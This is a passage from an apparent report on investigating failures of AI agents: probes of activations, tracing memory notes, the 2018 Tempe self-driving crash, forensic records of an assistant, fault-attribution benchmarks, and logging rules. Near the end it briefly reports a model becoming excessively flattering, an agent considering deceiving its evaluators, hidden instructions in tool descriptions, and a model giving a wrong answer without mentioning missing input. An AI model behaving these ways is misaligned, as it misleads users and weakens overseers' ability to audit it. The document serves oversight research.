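Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, studied two decisions that agents face in long tasks, whether to compress their history to save space and whether to recall something that is no longer in their context. The researchers collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs, and a language model marked where each operation was needed. They trained probes to predict these labels from the activations just before the agent's next action. The simplest probes reached an AUROC of 0.831 for compression and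 0.765 for recall. The table compares a slightly different version of the probe with the baselines.

| Predictor | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the context and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Word counts in the recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Activations computed from the recent text | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Activations computed from the full history | 0.829 | 0.780 |

Context length alone achieves most of the probe's score for predicting compression, but it barely helps predict recall. The word counts used only the task and the last two rounds of interaction, so the fairest comparison is with a probe on activations computed from the same text. That probe still scores about 0.15 higher than the word counts for both decisions.

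The study's design also shows that the text contained the information the probe used. When the researchers managed an agent's memory with the compression probe, they computed the activations with a separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, which read the agent's context. The agent itself could be a commercial model whose activations outsiders can't see. A good reader of the record can therefore do much of what a probe does. But the labels mark when another model judged that an operation was needed, and the researchers don't claim to have found what causes an agent to compress or recall anything.

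Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict whether an agent's next step required a tool. The probes took their input from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can try to label. They were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 51% for always guessing the more common answer. Probes trained on the original activations were more accurate, but their predictions are harder to trace to particular features.

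In a test of complete runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe indicated that a tool was needed in about three-quarters of those failures. This doesn't establish that the model detected the need for a tool and failed to act on it, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, not on the model's choices. The probe may only have learned which requests need a tool, and the study didn't test whether a classifier given only the text of those requests would do as well.

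A second probe predicted whether a tool call carried low, medium or high risk. Its accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. Most calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have scored almost as well, at 88.8% and 86.7%. But the probe found about 70% of the high-risk calls in each model, all of which would have been missed by always answering "low".

Tatsat and Shater also removed the most important features. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features changed the probe's answer in four of ten cases. They removed the features only from the data that the probe read, so the test shows what the probe relied on but couldn't have changed the agent's own choice.

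### Reading a decision and changing it

As in Sokoban, a probe can predict a choice from information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a probe correctly predicts that the invoice agent will pay 1041. Its prediction might depend on the number in the note, the age of the invoice, or some feature of the clerk's request that happened to accompany such payments in the training data. To find out which of these affects the agent's choice, researchers have to change each one and check whether the payment changes.

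In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed both the text and the activations. Their agent, based on gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key and pass through a door to reach a goal, choosing one of four directions at each step. The researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and made it choose immediately. The move it eventually chose had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. When the agent explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

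In 396 cases, they then gave the model the prompt from one decision followed by the start of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. On average, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that went with the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. The averages stayed within these ranges whether they transplanted about 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

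So the text strongly affects the choice, though possibly through its description of the position in the maze rather than its conclusion. Reasoning from another decision may describe a different position, and the model might use that description instead of the one in the prompt and choose a sensible move for the wrong position.

In a second experiment, the researchers made a much smaller change: they added one sentence to the reasoning, saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. This changed the model's preference every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

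Changing the activations had much less effect. The activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens predicted fairly well how settled the model was on a move. But when the researchers shifted these activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random shift. Replacing all of those tokens' activations in one layer with activations from another decision made the model switch in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

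This is a clear example of information that a probe can read but that gives little control over the model. The result doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. The push left the keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged, so the model could still draw on them, whereas a transplant replaced the reasoning itself. Also, the probe measured how settled the choice was, while the push was meant to change which move the model chose. Esakkiraja and colleagues got much larger effects by pushing throughout the run, so an intervention may fail only because it is too small or in the wrong place.

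What an investigator can learn from activations also depends on when they are recorded. Okcu and colleagues could read the agent's exact position from its activations 34.8% of the time before the reasoning, but 13.1% of the time by the end of it. Arghal and colleagues found a similar shift in the same model, whose activations represented a rough map and longer plans before the reasoning and the next move after it. Activations recorded when the agent acts may therefore reveal its choice but very little about the facts behind it.

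Experiments that change the written reasoning can also mislead. When Mendi and Bent cut their model's reasoning short, many decisions changed, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format. Keeping the real first half moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content mattered too, but less than the first test suggested.

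An investigator with Friday's full token record and a working copy of the model could use these methods on the invoice agent without reading any activations. They could stop the reasoning at different points, make the agent choose at each one, and find where 1041 becomes its most likely choice. They could then change the sentence just before that point, with a neutral change as a control. If the agent switches to 1047 only when the sentence about the note changes, the payment depended on that sentence. They would need a separate test on the note to find out why the agent wrote the sentence.

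## Experiments on agents that store and retrieve notes

The note behind Friday's payment is an ordinary sentence in a database, so anyone with access can read it without a probe. But by the time someone investigates, the software may have edited the note, merged it with another or deleted it. Even if the note is still there, it may never have reached the model.

### From writing to use

Many memory systems use a language model to pick facts out of a conversation and save them as short notes. The system revises the notes when newer information arrives. Later, a search selects a few that seem to fit the current request, and the harness adds them to the model's input. The Harlow payment could have gone wrong at any of these steps:

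| Step | What may have happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent swaps the two invoice numbers | Tuesday's email and the first version of the note |
| Editing or merging | The first note is right, but a later update swaps the numbers | Every version, with the update that produced it |
| Retrieval | The search returns Harlow's address and misses the note about the invoices | The search query and its results |
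| Delivery | The harness cuts the correct note "Harlow replaced invoice 1041 with 1047" after "1041" | The exact request to the model |
| Use | The agent ignores a correct note and pays the older invoice | The request, plus reruns with the note changed |

In all five cases, Friday's input and action log contains the same request and the same payment.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, studied 160 wrong answers from four memory systems. For each one, people looked for the earliest faulty operation that decided the outcome, meaning that the answer would have been right if that operation and everything after it had worked. The faulty operation can come long before the wrong answer, for example when an update overwrites a correct note. A chronological log can run to tens of megabytes without showing which later notes depended on an earlier one, so the researchers recorded each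 operation's inputs and outputs and linked them in a graph.

Finding the fault automatically was still hard. With GPT-5.4, a program that followed the links identified the right operation in 38% of cases. A simpler program that searched the recorded operations as text, without the links, did so in 46%. Both programs started with the correct answer, which an investigator may not have.

*MemFail* (2026) gives an example of a retrieval fault. The store contained enough information to infer that a woman writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown, but the search returned a vaguer note, that she writes them "only during certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe" instead of "no". Someone who checked only the store could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the information.

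### Restoring a missing result

Mehrotra and colleagues designed LACUNA to separate errors caused by missing information from errors in the work itself. Its tasks have 64 steps with known answers. In one task, Store–Recall, the agent receives a four-digit number at every odd step. At every even step, it learns which of the last four numbers it must repeat. The harness clears the model's context before each step and gives back only the four latest results. Two of those are answers to earlier recall steps, so the model sees only two of the four numbers it might need.

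For each step where the required number was missing, the researchers tried three versions of the prompt. All four models answered every such step correctly when the number was restored. They were right 11.3% of the time on average when nothing was added, and never when an irrelevant number of the same length was added.

This tests causation because the model, task and step stay the same and only the added information changes. Adding an irrelevant number shows whether a longer prompt is enough to help. If only the right number corrects the answer, its absence caused the error.

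The result is less surprising than the percentages make it look, since the model only has to repeat a number in this step. The models probably scored zero with the irrelevant number because they repeated it instead. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the 11.3% to lucky guesses, but a blind guess at a four-digit number would succeed once in 10,000 tries. More likely, the models picked from the numbers still in their input, which sometimes included the right one as the answer to an earlier recall step.

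Two other tasks required more than copying. In Stepwise Maximum, each answer is the largest of several numbers, including two earlier results. Accuracy over whole runs was 64.2% with nothing added, 71.4% with irrelevant values and 100% with the missing results restored. In Stepwise Sum, each answer adds a new number to two of the last 16 answers. One memory had room for all 16 but discarded whichever the agent had used least recently, so it lost some that the agent still needed. Accuracy was 41.0% with nothing added, 44.4% with irrelevant answers and 93.4% with the discarded answers restored.

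These comparisons can identify a memory problem only if the model can do the step when no information is missing. In a *full-information control*, the harness supplied every earlier result the model might need. Three of the models got every Stepwise Sum answer right, but GPT-4.1 Mini got 4% right. It got them all right with a calculator, so its problem was arithmetic. The researchers therefore excluded it from their analysis of memory loss on that task.

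The equivalent control for the invoice agent is to put Tuesday's email directly into Friday's prompt. If the agent still pays invoice 1041, a better note might not have helped.

The Harlow note was wrong rather than missing, so an investigator should try replacing it as well as deleting it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) compares these two interventions in robots, either emptying a robot's memory or replacing it with the memory from a run with the opposite target. Replacing the memory sent the robot towards that opposite target more often than emptying it did, by 58 percentage points at an early moment and 67 at a later one. Emptying a memory may change an action just because an empty memory is unusual, so a move towards the transplanted target is much better evidence that the robot uses its memory's contents.

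### Errors that spread to later steps

A single missing result can cause many later errors. In one Stepwise Sum run, the agent could see only its last 12 answers, and the first missing input came at step 14. By the end, 45 of the 64 answers were wrong. In 19 of these, an input was missing. In the other 26, the agent had all its inputs and added them correctly, but at least one input was an earlier wrong answer. Mehrotra and colleagues identified these 26 errors by redoing each sum with the agent's earlier answers and checking that the result matched the agent's.

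Someone who examined one of those 26 steps alone would find complete inputs and correct arithmetic. The models' replies don't reliably reveal the original gap either. In a run with a smaller memory, step 7 required answers 1 and 5, but the models had access only to answer 5. GPT-5.6 gave a wrong total without mentioning the missing answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that answer 1 was unavailable but continued.

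The invoice agent could pass on its mistake in the same way. After paying invoice 1041, it might save a note that Harlow's account is settled. That conclusion would be sensible given its records, but the note might lead the agent to reject a reminder about invoice 1047.

### What real logs can show

VESTIGE, Mehrotra and colleagues' second tool, uses the logs of software agents to estimate which earlier results each step needs, since real tasks don't come with a list of them. It tracks every version of every file that an agent read or wrote, and treats each edit as dependent on the files the agent had read since its previous edit. It then traces these dependencies back from the files that a known correct fix changes. In 36 artificial cases with known dependencies, VESTIGE kept every file the task required and left out a planted distraction.

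The researchers applied it to 72,562 runs. Their clearest finding comes from 4,987 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing tasks. They measured how often agents reread a file as more text accumulated after they last read it. In failed runs, the rereading rate for files relevant to the solution fell by an extra 4.9% each time the amount of text doubled, relative to other files and to successful runs. From 500 to 32,000 tokens, the extra decline adds up to about 26%.

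VESTIGE can't show whether the agents failed because they lost track of important files or because they had settled on a wrong approach and so had little reason to reread those files.

Another of its comparisons shows that an association can mislead. Coding tools often show only part of a long file, so an agent may edit the file without having seen a line that the correct fix changes. The researchers found 3,592 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in which the tool left out such a line. The agent succeeded in 48.5% of runs where it saw the line before editing the file and 35.8% of runs where it didn't. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, the researchers found no clear difference in success rates. The OpenHands logs also lack the exact prompt for each model call, so they can show that a tool returned some text but not whether that text was still in the context later.

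*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) provides stronger evidence about cause because it reports experiments that deleted parts of agents' histories. Mini-SWE-agent solved 69 tasks when the software waited before deleting 25% of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and tool results, but only 31 when the software deleted them immediately. Missing information may not explain the entire drop, because deleting individual tokens also left fragments that agents sometimes mistook for damaged files and tried to repair.

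### Delivered but not used

An agent can also receive a useful note and not use it. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) measured how often this happens with a system called MemUse.

One part of MemUse sits between the agent and its memory, where it logs when the software creates, changes, searches for or delivers a note. Another part records every request to the model, including text that the harness inserts but never saves in its own history. For each delivery, MemUse stores a hash of the delivered text and its location in the request, and checks both against the recorded request. It also logs when the harness removes or rewrites earlier messages. With these records, the researchers can rebuild the input to each model call and distinguish a delivered note from the rest of that input.

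They need that separation because an agent may already know what a note contains. Suppose a note recommends a delay between retries in a function called fetch(). The agent receives the note at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, MemUse does not count the note as acted on. If it had only asked at step 4 whether a delay was needed, the note's influence is undetermined. If it had only printed the code at step 4, MemUse counts the note as acted on.

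Xu and colleagues ran a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified 16 times with three memory systems, for 8,000 task attempts in total. A language model then judged the notes delivered to the agent, counting a note again when it arrived in a new context.

| Memory system | Notes judged | Relevant | Relevant but unused | Acted on | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 21,270 | 1,247 | 51% | 112 | 84 | 10 |
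| Mem0 (two configurations) | 93,624 | 1,142 | 78% | 281 | 194 | 4 |
| TencentDB Agent Memory | 57,300 | 4,118 | 75% | 321 | 143 | 2 |

The agent acted on only 714 of about 172,000 notes, or 0.4%. Its success rate stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its rate without memory. So finding a note in the model's input is weak evidence that it affected what the agent did. Checking only the action the agent took when a note arrived would miss about half of the 714 notes, because the agent first acted on them at a later step.

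Xu and colleagues didn't check the judge against human readers. A note can also count as "acted on" when the agent would have behaved the same way without it. For example, even if the agent would have paid 1041 anyway, MemUse would probably count the faulty Harlow note as acted on in Friday's payment, because the note names 1041 and the clerk's request doesn't.

Checking whether notes are true won't find all the harmful ones. Evidence in the record contradicted only 3 of the 16 notes that did harm. In one case, a note about a different bug sent the agent to the wrong part of a documentation program, though it recovered and solved the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false note can also cause an action without justifying it. An audit that lists only the evidence in favour of paying 1041 could therefore omit the note that led to the payment.

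### Reconstructing a user's profile from the store

In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's stored memory reveals about its user. They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts, such as a skill, a past event or a preference for blunt feedback. An assistant helped each user with 31 everyday tasks, where the facts could come up without being asked for directly. Another language model then tried to reconstruct the facts from the assistant's memory, and a judge scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

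When the reading model had the full store, the average score was 0.61 to 0.62 for three memory systems. The fourth system's store was too long for the model to read at once. When the model had only the five notes that a system's own search returned for each fact, scores were between 0.47 and 0.54 across all four systems. These differences did not show up in task completion, because the assistants completed at least 99.8% of the tasks even with no memory.

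The table counts the facts, out of 1,550, that scored at least 0.75.

| Memory system | From the full store | From five retrieved notes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript | 982 | 682 |
| A-Mem | 950 | 769 |
| Mem0 | 961 | 628 |

Ma and colleagues also examined where the rest was lost. With A-Mem's full store, 600 facts were not adequately recovered. In 45 cases the task gave the fact no real chance to come up, in 51 the assistant never approached the topic, and in 4 the simulated user held back information. They classed the other 500 as memory failures because the user had revealed enough during the conversation.

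That label overstates the memory systems' faults. Even the complete transcript has 481 such failures, so those facts must have been lost when the model read the transcript or when the judge scored the model's answer. A-Mem and Mem0 did almost as well as the transcript, so writing the notes seems to have lost little. Retrieval caused the clearest loss, between 181 and 333 facts.

For an investigator, the full store shows what the agent could have known, while the retrieved notes are closer to what it saw when it made a decision. The gap is particularly large for one-off events such as the Harlow correction, which scored 0.23 to 0.35 from retrieved notes, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for preferences about how the assistant should help. The users were simulated and had deliberately distinctive traits, so the scores may not carry over to real customers or suppliers.

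### Why a final snapshot isn't enough

Suppose an investigator copies the invoice agent's notes on Monday and finds a correct one, with the instruction to pay 1047. Friday's search may have missed a note that was correct all along, or the note may have been wrong on Friday and an automatic clean-up corrected it over the weekend. The snapshot would be the same in both cases. More frequent snapshots help, but Xu and colleagues point out that they show only the net change between two captures. If a note became wrong on Thursday and right again on Saturday, copies from Wednesday and Sunday would show no change.

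Several systems instead keep a history of changes to their memory. *Cognis* (2026) saves each update as a new version with a link to the one it replaced. *ChronoMem* (2026) records every write in an append-only log and saves snapshots of the whole memory, so it can restore an earlier state without replaying every write.

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) stores each fact with its source and the period when it was current. In the paper's example, a user mentions on day 1 that a payments service runs on version 14 of the database program PostgreSQL. On day 3 the agent reads an old document that gives version 12. LEDGER ranks users above documents as sources, so it marks this value as disputed and never retrieves it. On day 9 a log shows a move to version 16. A query on day 10 then returns 16 as the current version and 14 as the version on day 6.

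LEDGER also rejects any new value that doesn't appear in the source text. This check would catch an invented invoice number but not the invoice agent's mistake, because Harlow's email contains both 1041 and 1047.

Merged notes also need links to the notes they came from. Without these links, an investigator who finds an error in one note can't tell which other notes it spread to. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes graphs that record these links and let software delete everything derived from a note, but the method assumes the graph is complete.

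Even a perfect version history doesn't show what the model read. *Memorix* (2026) makes this point about project files: the history of each file doesn't identify the set that the agent was supposed to read together. To follow a note all the way to a decision, a memory log therefore needs:

- every version of each note, with its time, its source and the operation that wrote, merged or deleted it
- every search, with the query and the versions it returned
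- the exact text that reached the model, the call that contained it, and any later removal from the context

With this log, an investigator could show that the agent's input on Friday included the reversed numbers and trace them to Tuesday's email, but could not show that the numbers changed the payment.

Such a log can conflict with a request to delete information. When a user tells LEDGER to forget a fact, it erases all current and past values and keeps only a marker of the deletion. If that had happened to the Harlow note over the weekend, the investigator would know on Monday that a note had existed but not which invoice it named. LEDGER's deletion doesn't reach older snapshots or the logs of Friday's run, so the text might survive there. Islam and colleagues point out that a company using the system would have to clear those too.

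## Investigations of deployed systems and the records they rely on

Accident investigators have to use whatever records the system kept, whereas researchers can decide what to record before they run an experiment. One of the best-documented cases involves a self-driving car.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and Uber gave it the data the driving software had recorded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

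| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
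| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that type of object and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the history. After each change, it usually treated the woman as stationary at first, and if the new classification lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane like ordinary traffic. The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that would have shown she was crossing the road. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to avoid sudden stops for false alarms.

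The sensor input and the braking alone would have fitted several explanations. The software might have missed the woman completely, or tracked her correctly and misjudged the distance. Investigators could also have mistaken the car's slight slowdown between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact for a late reaction to her, when the software had planned it for a right turn at the next junction.

The log wasn't enough by itself either. Investigators also had to know the software's rule about tracking history to understand why the predictions kept resetting. They could read the log easily because engineers had built the software to produce named categories before it chose an action. A single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would have produced no such entries, and explaining its choice would have been more like the work on the Sokoban networks.

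Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is evidence that better software could have avoided the crash, but it doesn't show that keeping the tracking history made the difference by itself, because the new version contained other changes.

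The software's behaviour was only part of the explanation for the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat failed to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators.

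### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the records of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant based on a language model. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can send messages, edit files and control a web browser. The researchers installed it on a virtual machine, gave it tasks and copied the disk after each one. They compared the copies and read the source code to work out which files each kind of action creates or changes.

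The session transcripts were the richest source, containing the user's messages, every tool call with its result, and whatever reasoning the model's provider returned. Deleting a session only renames its transcript. The disk also holds old copies of the settings, a list of scheduled tasks, and the agent's memory, which is mainly text files the agent can edit.

These files may have changed since the incident, so investigators can't find out what information the agent had just by opening them. Gruber and Hilgert describe how to work from the transcripts instead. When the agent reads or edits a file with a tool, the transcript records the content of that operation, so investigators can rebuild earlier versions of the file. The transcripts also mark each compaction, where OpenClaw replaced part of a long conversation with a summary.

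If the invoice agent ran on OpenClaw, Tuesday's transcript would contain the faulty note as the agent first wrote it, even if the agent had corrected the file by Monday. But the transcripts wouldn't show a correction that a clerk made by hand.

Other gaps are harder to fill. OpenClaw doesn't save the complete context it assembles for each model call. It sometimes keeps a list of the memory files it inserted, but the list may describe only the latest state. Separate runtime logs can show which tools the model had, but OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old each time it starts. An investigator who restarts it before copying the disk could therefore destroy evidence.

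The transcripts may also contain only the provider's summary of the agent's reasoning. Rerunning the agent can't replace the missing records, because the same request can lead to different actions. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, when asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file of things to check regularly. They studied only the disk, so a copy of the computer's working memory or network traffic might fill some of the gaps.

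### Finding the faulty step in a trace

Even with a good transcript, investigators still have to find where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models could do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In each, three experts marked the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

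The experts needed about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best automatic method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best method for finding the exact step was right in only 14.2%.

Scores have since risen a lot, mainly because of better methods. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first builds a graph of which steps used information from earlier ones. A language model then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through the graph and picks the decisive error. In one example, one agent correctly retrieved a film ranking at step 12, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the resulting wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA picked step 16 as the decisive error.

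DeFA found the exact faulty step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the Who&When failures, depending on the language model. When Deng and colleagues gave the same models the whole log and asked for the faulty step, the models identified it in 14.7% to 17.9% of failures. But their answers were within three steps of the right one 61% to 73% of the time, about as often as DeFA's, so simple prompting can still show an investigator roughly where to start reading.

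Faults are also easier to locate when the log contains more than the agents' outputs. Who&When logs record what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably locate the fault from these logs in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and system descriptions. Given all of this information, a language-model agent that searched the trace found the faulty step in 30.3% of cases, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised the result to 33.3%.

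These figures assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. Without it, the 30.3% fell to 26.1%.

The best scores come from failures that researchers created on purpose. Each failure in Who&When Pro comes from one error inserted into a recorded run, so the cause is known. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to rank the steps of a run by their words and short strings of characters. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 90.9% of the Who&When Pro cases, but in only 27.1% of the TraceElephant cases.

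| Method | Who&When (natural failures) | TraceElephant (natural failures) | Who&When Pro (inserted errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025, Zhang and colleagues | 14.2% | – | – |
| Whole log in one prompt, Deng and colleagues | 14.7–17.9% | – | 68.3–71.7% |
| DeFA, Deng and colleagues | 48.9–52.7% | – | 76.3–80.3% |
| Agent with the full trace, Chen and colleagues | – | 30.3% | – |
| RecordRoute, Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% | 90.9% |

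The second row is the most informative, because the same models with the same simple method did about four times as well on inserted errors as on natural ones. This may be partly because the Who&When Pro runs are shorter, averaging about six candidate steps compared with 27 in TraceElephant. RecordRoute's success with little more than word counts also suggests that inserted errors often have recognisable wording. An investigator should therefore expect results closer to those for natural failures.

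The benchmarks also sometimes define "faulty step" differently. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent assigned to check for it misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second agent's check. Suppose a second agent was meant to compare each of the invoice agent's payments with the supplier's emails. The decisive step would be Friday's failed check under Chen and colleagues' rule, but Tuesday's note under the Who&When rule.

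Even a correct label doesn't prove what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody reading a finished transcript can reliably tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. In their example, from a collection of attacks on agents, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. The high share came from how the designers built the collection, so it isn't evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

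They propose that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should test the claim with a branching replay that changes only that history. They describe four such changes. An investigator could correct the faulty Harlow note, replace it with harmless text of the same length, insert it into a session that never had it, or keep its wording but present it as coming from the clerk.

How the harness labels a piece of text can strongly affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when it came from the model's own reasoning. A log therefore needs to record how the harness labelled each piece of text as well as the text itself.

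### Proposals for what to keep

Ezell and colleagues identify the information needed to check each possible cause of an incident. They divide the causes into three groups. System factors include training, the system prompt and the harness. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

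The activity log is most useful for the last two groups. Investigating system factors often requires documentation and access to the system. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, a cause that no conversation transcript could have shown. Similarly, the log in the Tempe investigation recorded the classifications, but investigators also had to know the design rule behind the predictions.

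Ezell and colleagues also want information about the tools. For example, a tool's description can contain hidden instructions, and a coding agent may miss a bug because its harness doesn't show it every error message.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, make a narrower and more detailed proposal. They distinguish four places where an agent's information can be: the model's working context, the history of the session, long-term memory, and the outside environment. The harness would write a record whenever information moves between them, such as when it:

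- loads a tool result, a rule or a saved note into the context
- shortens the context, or writes or merges notes
- carries out an action, or passes a task to another agent
- restores an earlier state

Each record would identify the step's inputs and outputs, where that information originated, who authorised the step, and what checks the harness ran. It would also contain a hash of the previous record, making later changes to the log easier to detect.

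For the invoice agent, these records would link Friday's payment to the note in the context, the note to Tuesday's session, and that session to Harlow's email, but they wouldn't show that the note caused the payment.

The proposal also covers a kind of hidden state that a record of the model's requests can miss. Suppose an agent abandons a plan and the harness removes the plan's text from the next request. If the server keeps the old KV cache, the text can still affect the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The records they propose would therefore identify which cache the server used after each restoration, but wouldn't store its contents.

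Shah and Kathrotia tested a working version on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a fault. By following the links between records, they identified the faulty step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. This fell to 48.3% when they removed the information about which pieces of text came from which. Using a log of tool calls alone, they identified the step in 16.7% of the faulty runs, and using records in a standard tracing format, in 10.8%.

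These results show that the extra fields can expose the faults they were designed for. They are much weaker evidence about real incidents, because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the fields and the six types of fault.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

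The Article lists required log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

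As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The dates that apply therefore depend on any later amendments to the Act.

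Article 12 doesn't mention activations, hidden reasoning or an agent's stored memory. A provider might reasonably treat writing a note as an event that helps identify a risk, but the Article doesn't explicitly require this. Many agents also fall outside these rules. Paying a company's suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the invoice agent probably wouldn't need an Article 12 log.

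Keeping logs for six months can also be too short for an agent with long-term memory. If the invoice agent saved a faulty note in January and first used it in September, the company might already have deleted the January log. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the relevant parts of a session for as long as the agent keeps any memory that came from them.

### Objections to fuller records

The most serious objection is about privacy, because a complete record of an assistant's work may contain private emails, browsing history and details about people who never agreed to use the assistant. To address this, Ezell and colleagues separate what a company puts in an incident report from what it keeps and gives to investigators on request, so sensitive material doesn't have to go into a public database.

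Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing some identifiers as keyed hashes, which are hard to reverse or guess without a secret key, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. This protects privacy but makes investigation harder. If the company keeps only a hash of the Harlow note, an investigator with the key can check whether a suspected wording was the original, but can't recover a wording that nobody thinks to try. Screenshots are harder to protect because a hash can't replace an image that investigators need to see, though a company can crop them or black out personal details.

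Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes each, and most record types took less than 25 microseconds to write. At that size, a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte, plus whatever text the company keeps, and a million such runs would add about half a terabyte a day. Screenshots can take much more space, from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes for a single run. Saving all the activations would take far more space, so recomputing them is usually better.

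People's time may cost more than storage, since the Who&When experts needed nearly half an hour per failure. Kirgis and colleagues reply that analysing existing logs still costs far less than running additional evaluations. They also point out that an agent may consider deceiving its evaluators and then answer honestly. More tests of final answers wouldn't reveal that it had considered deception.

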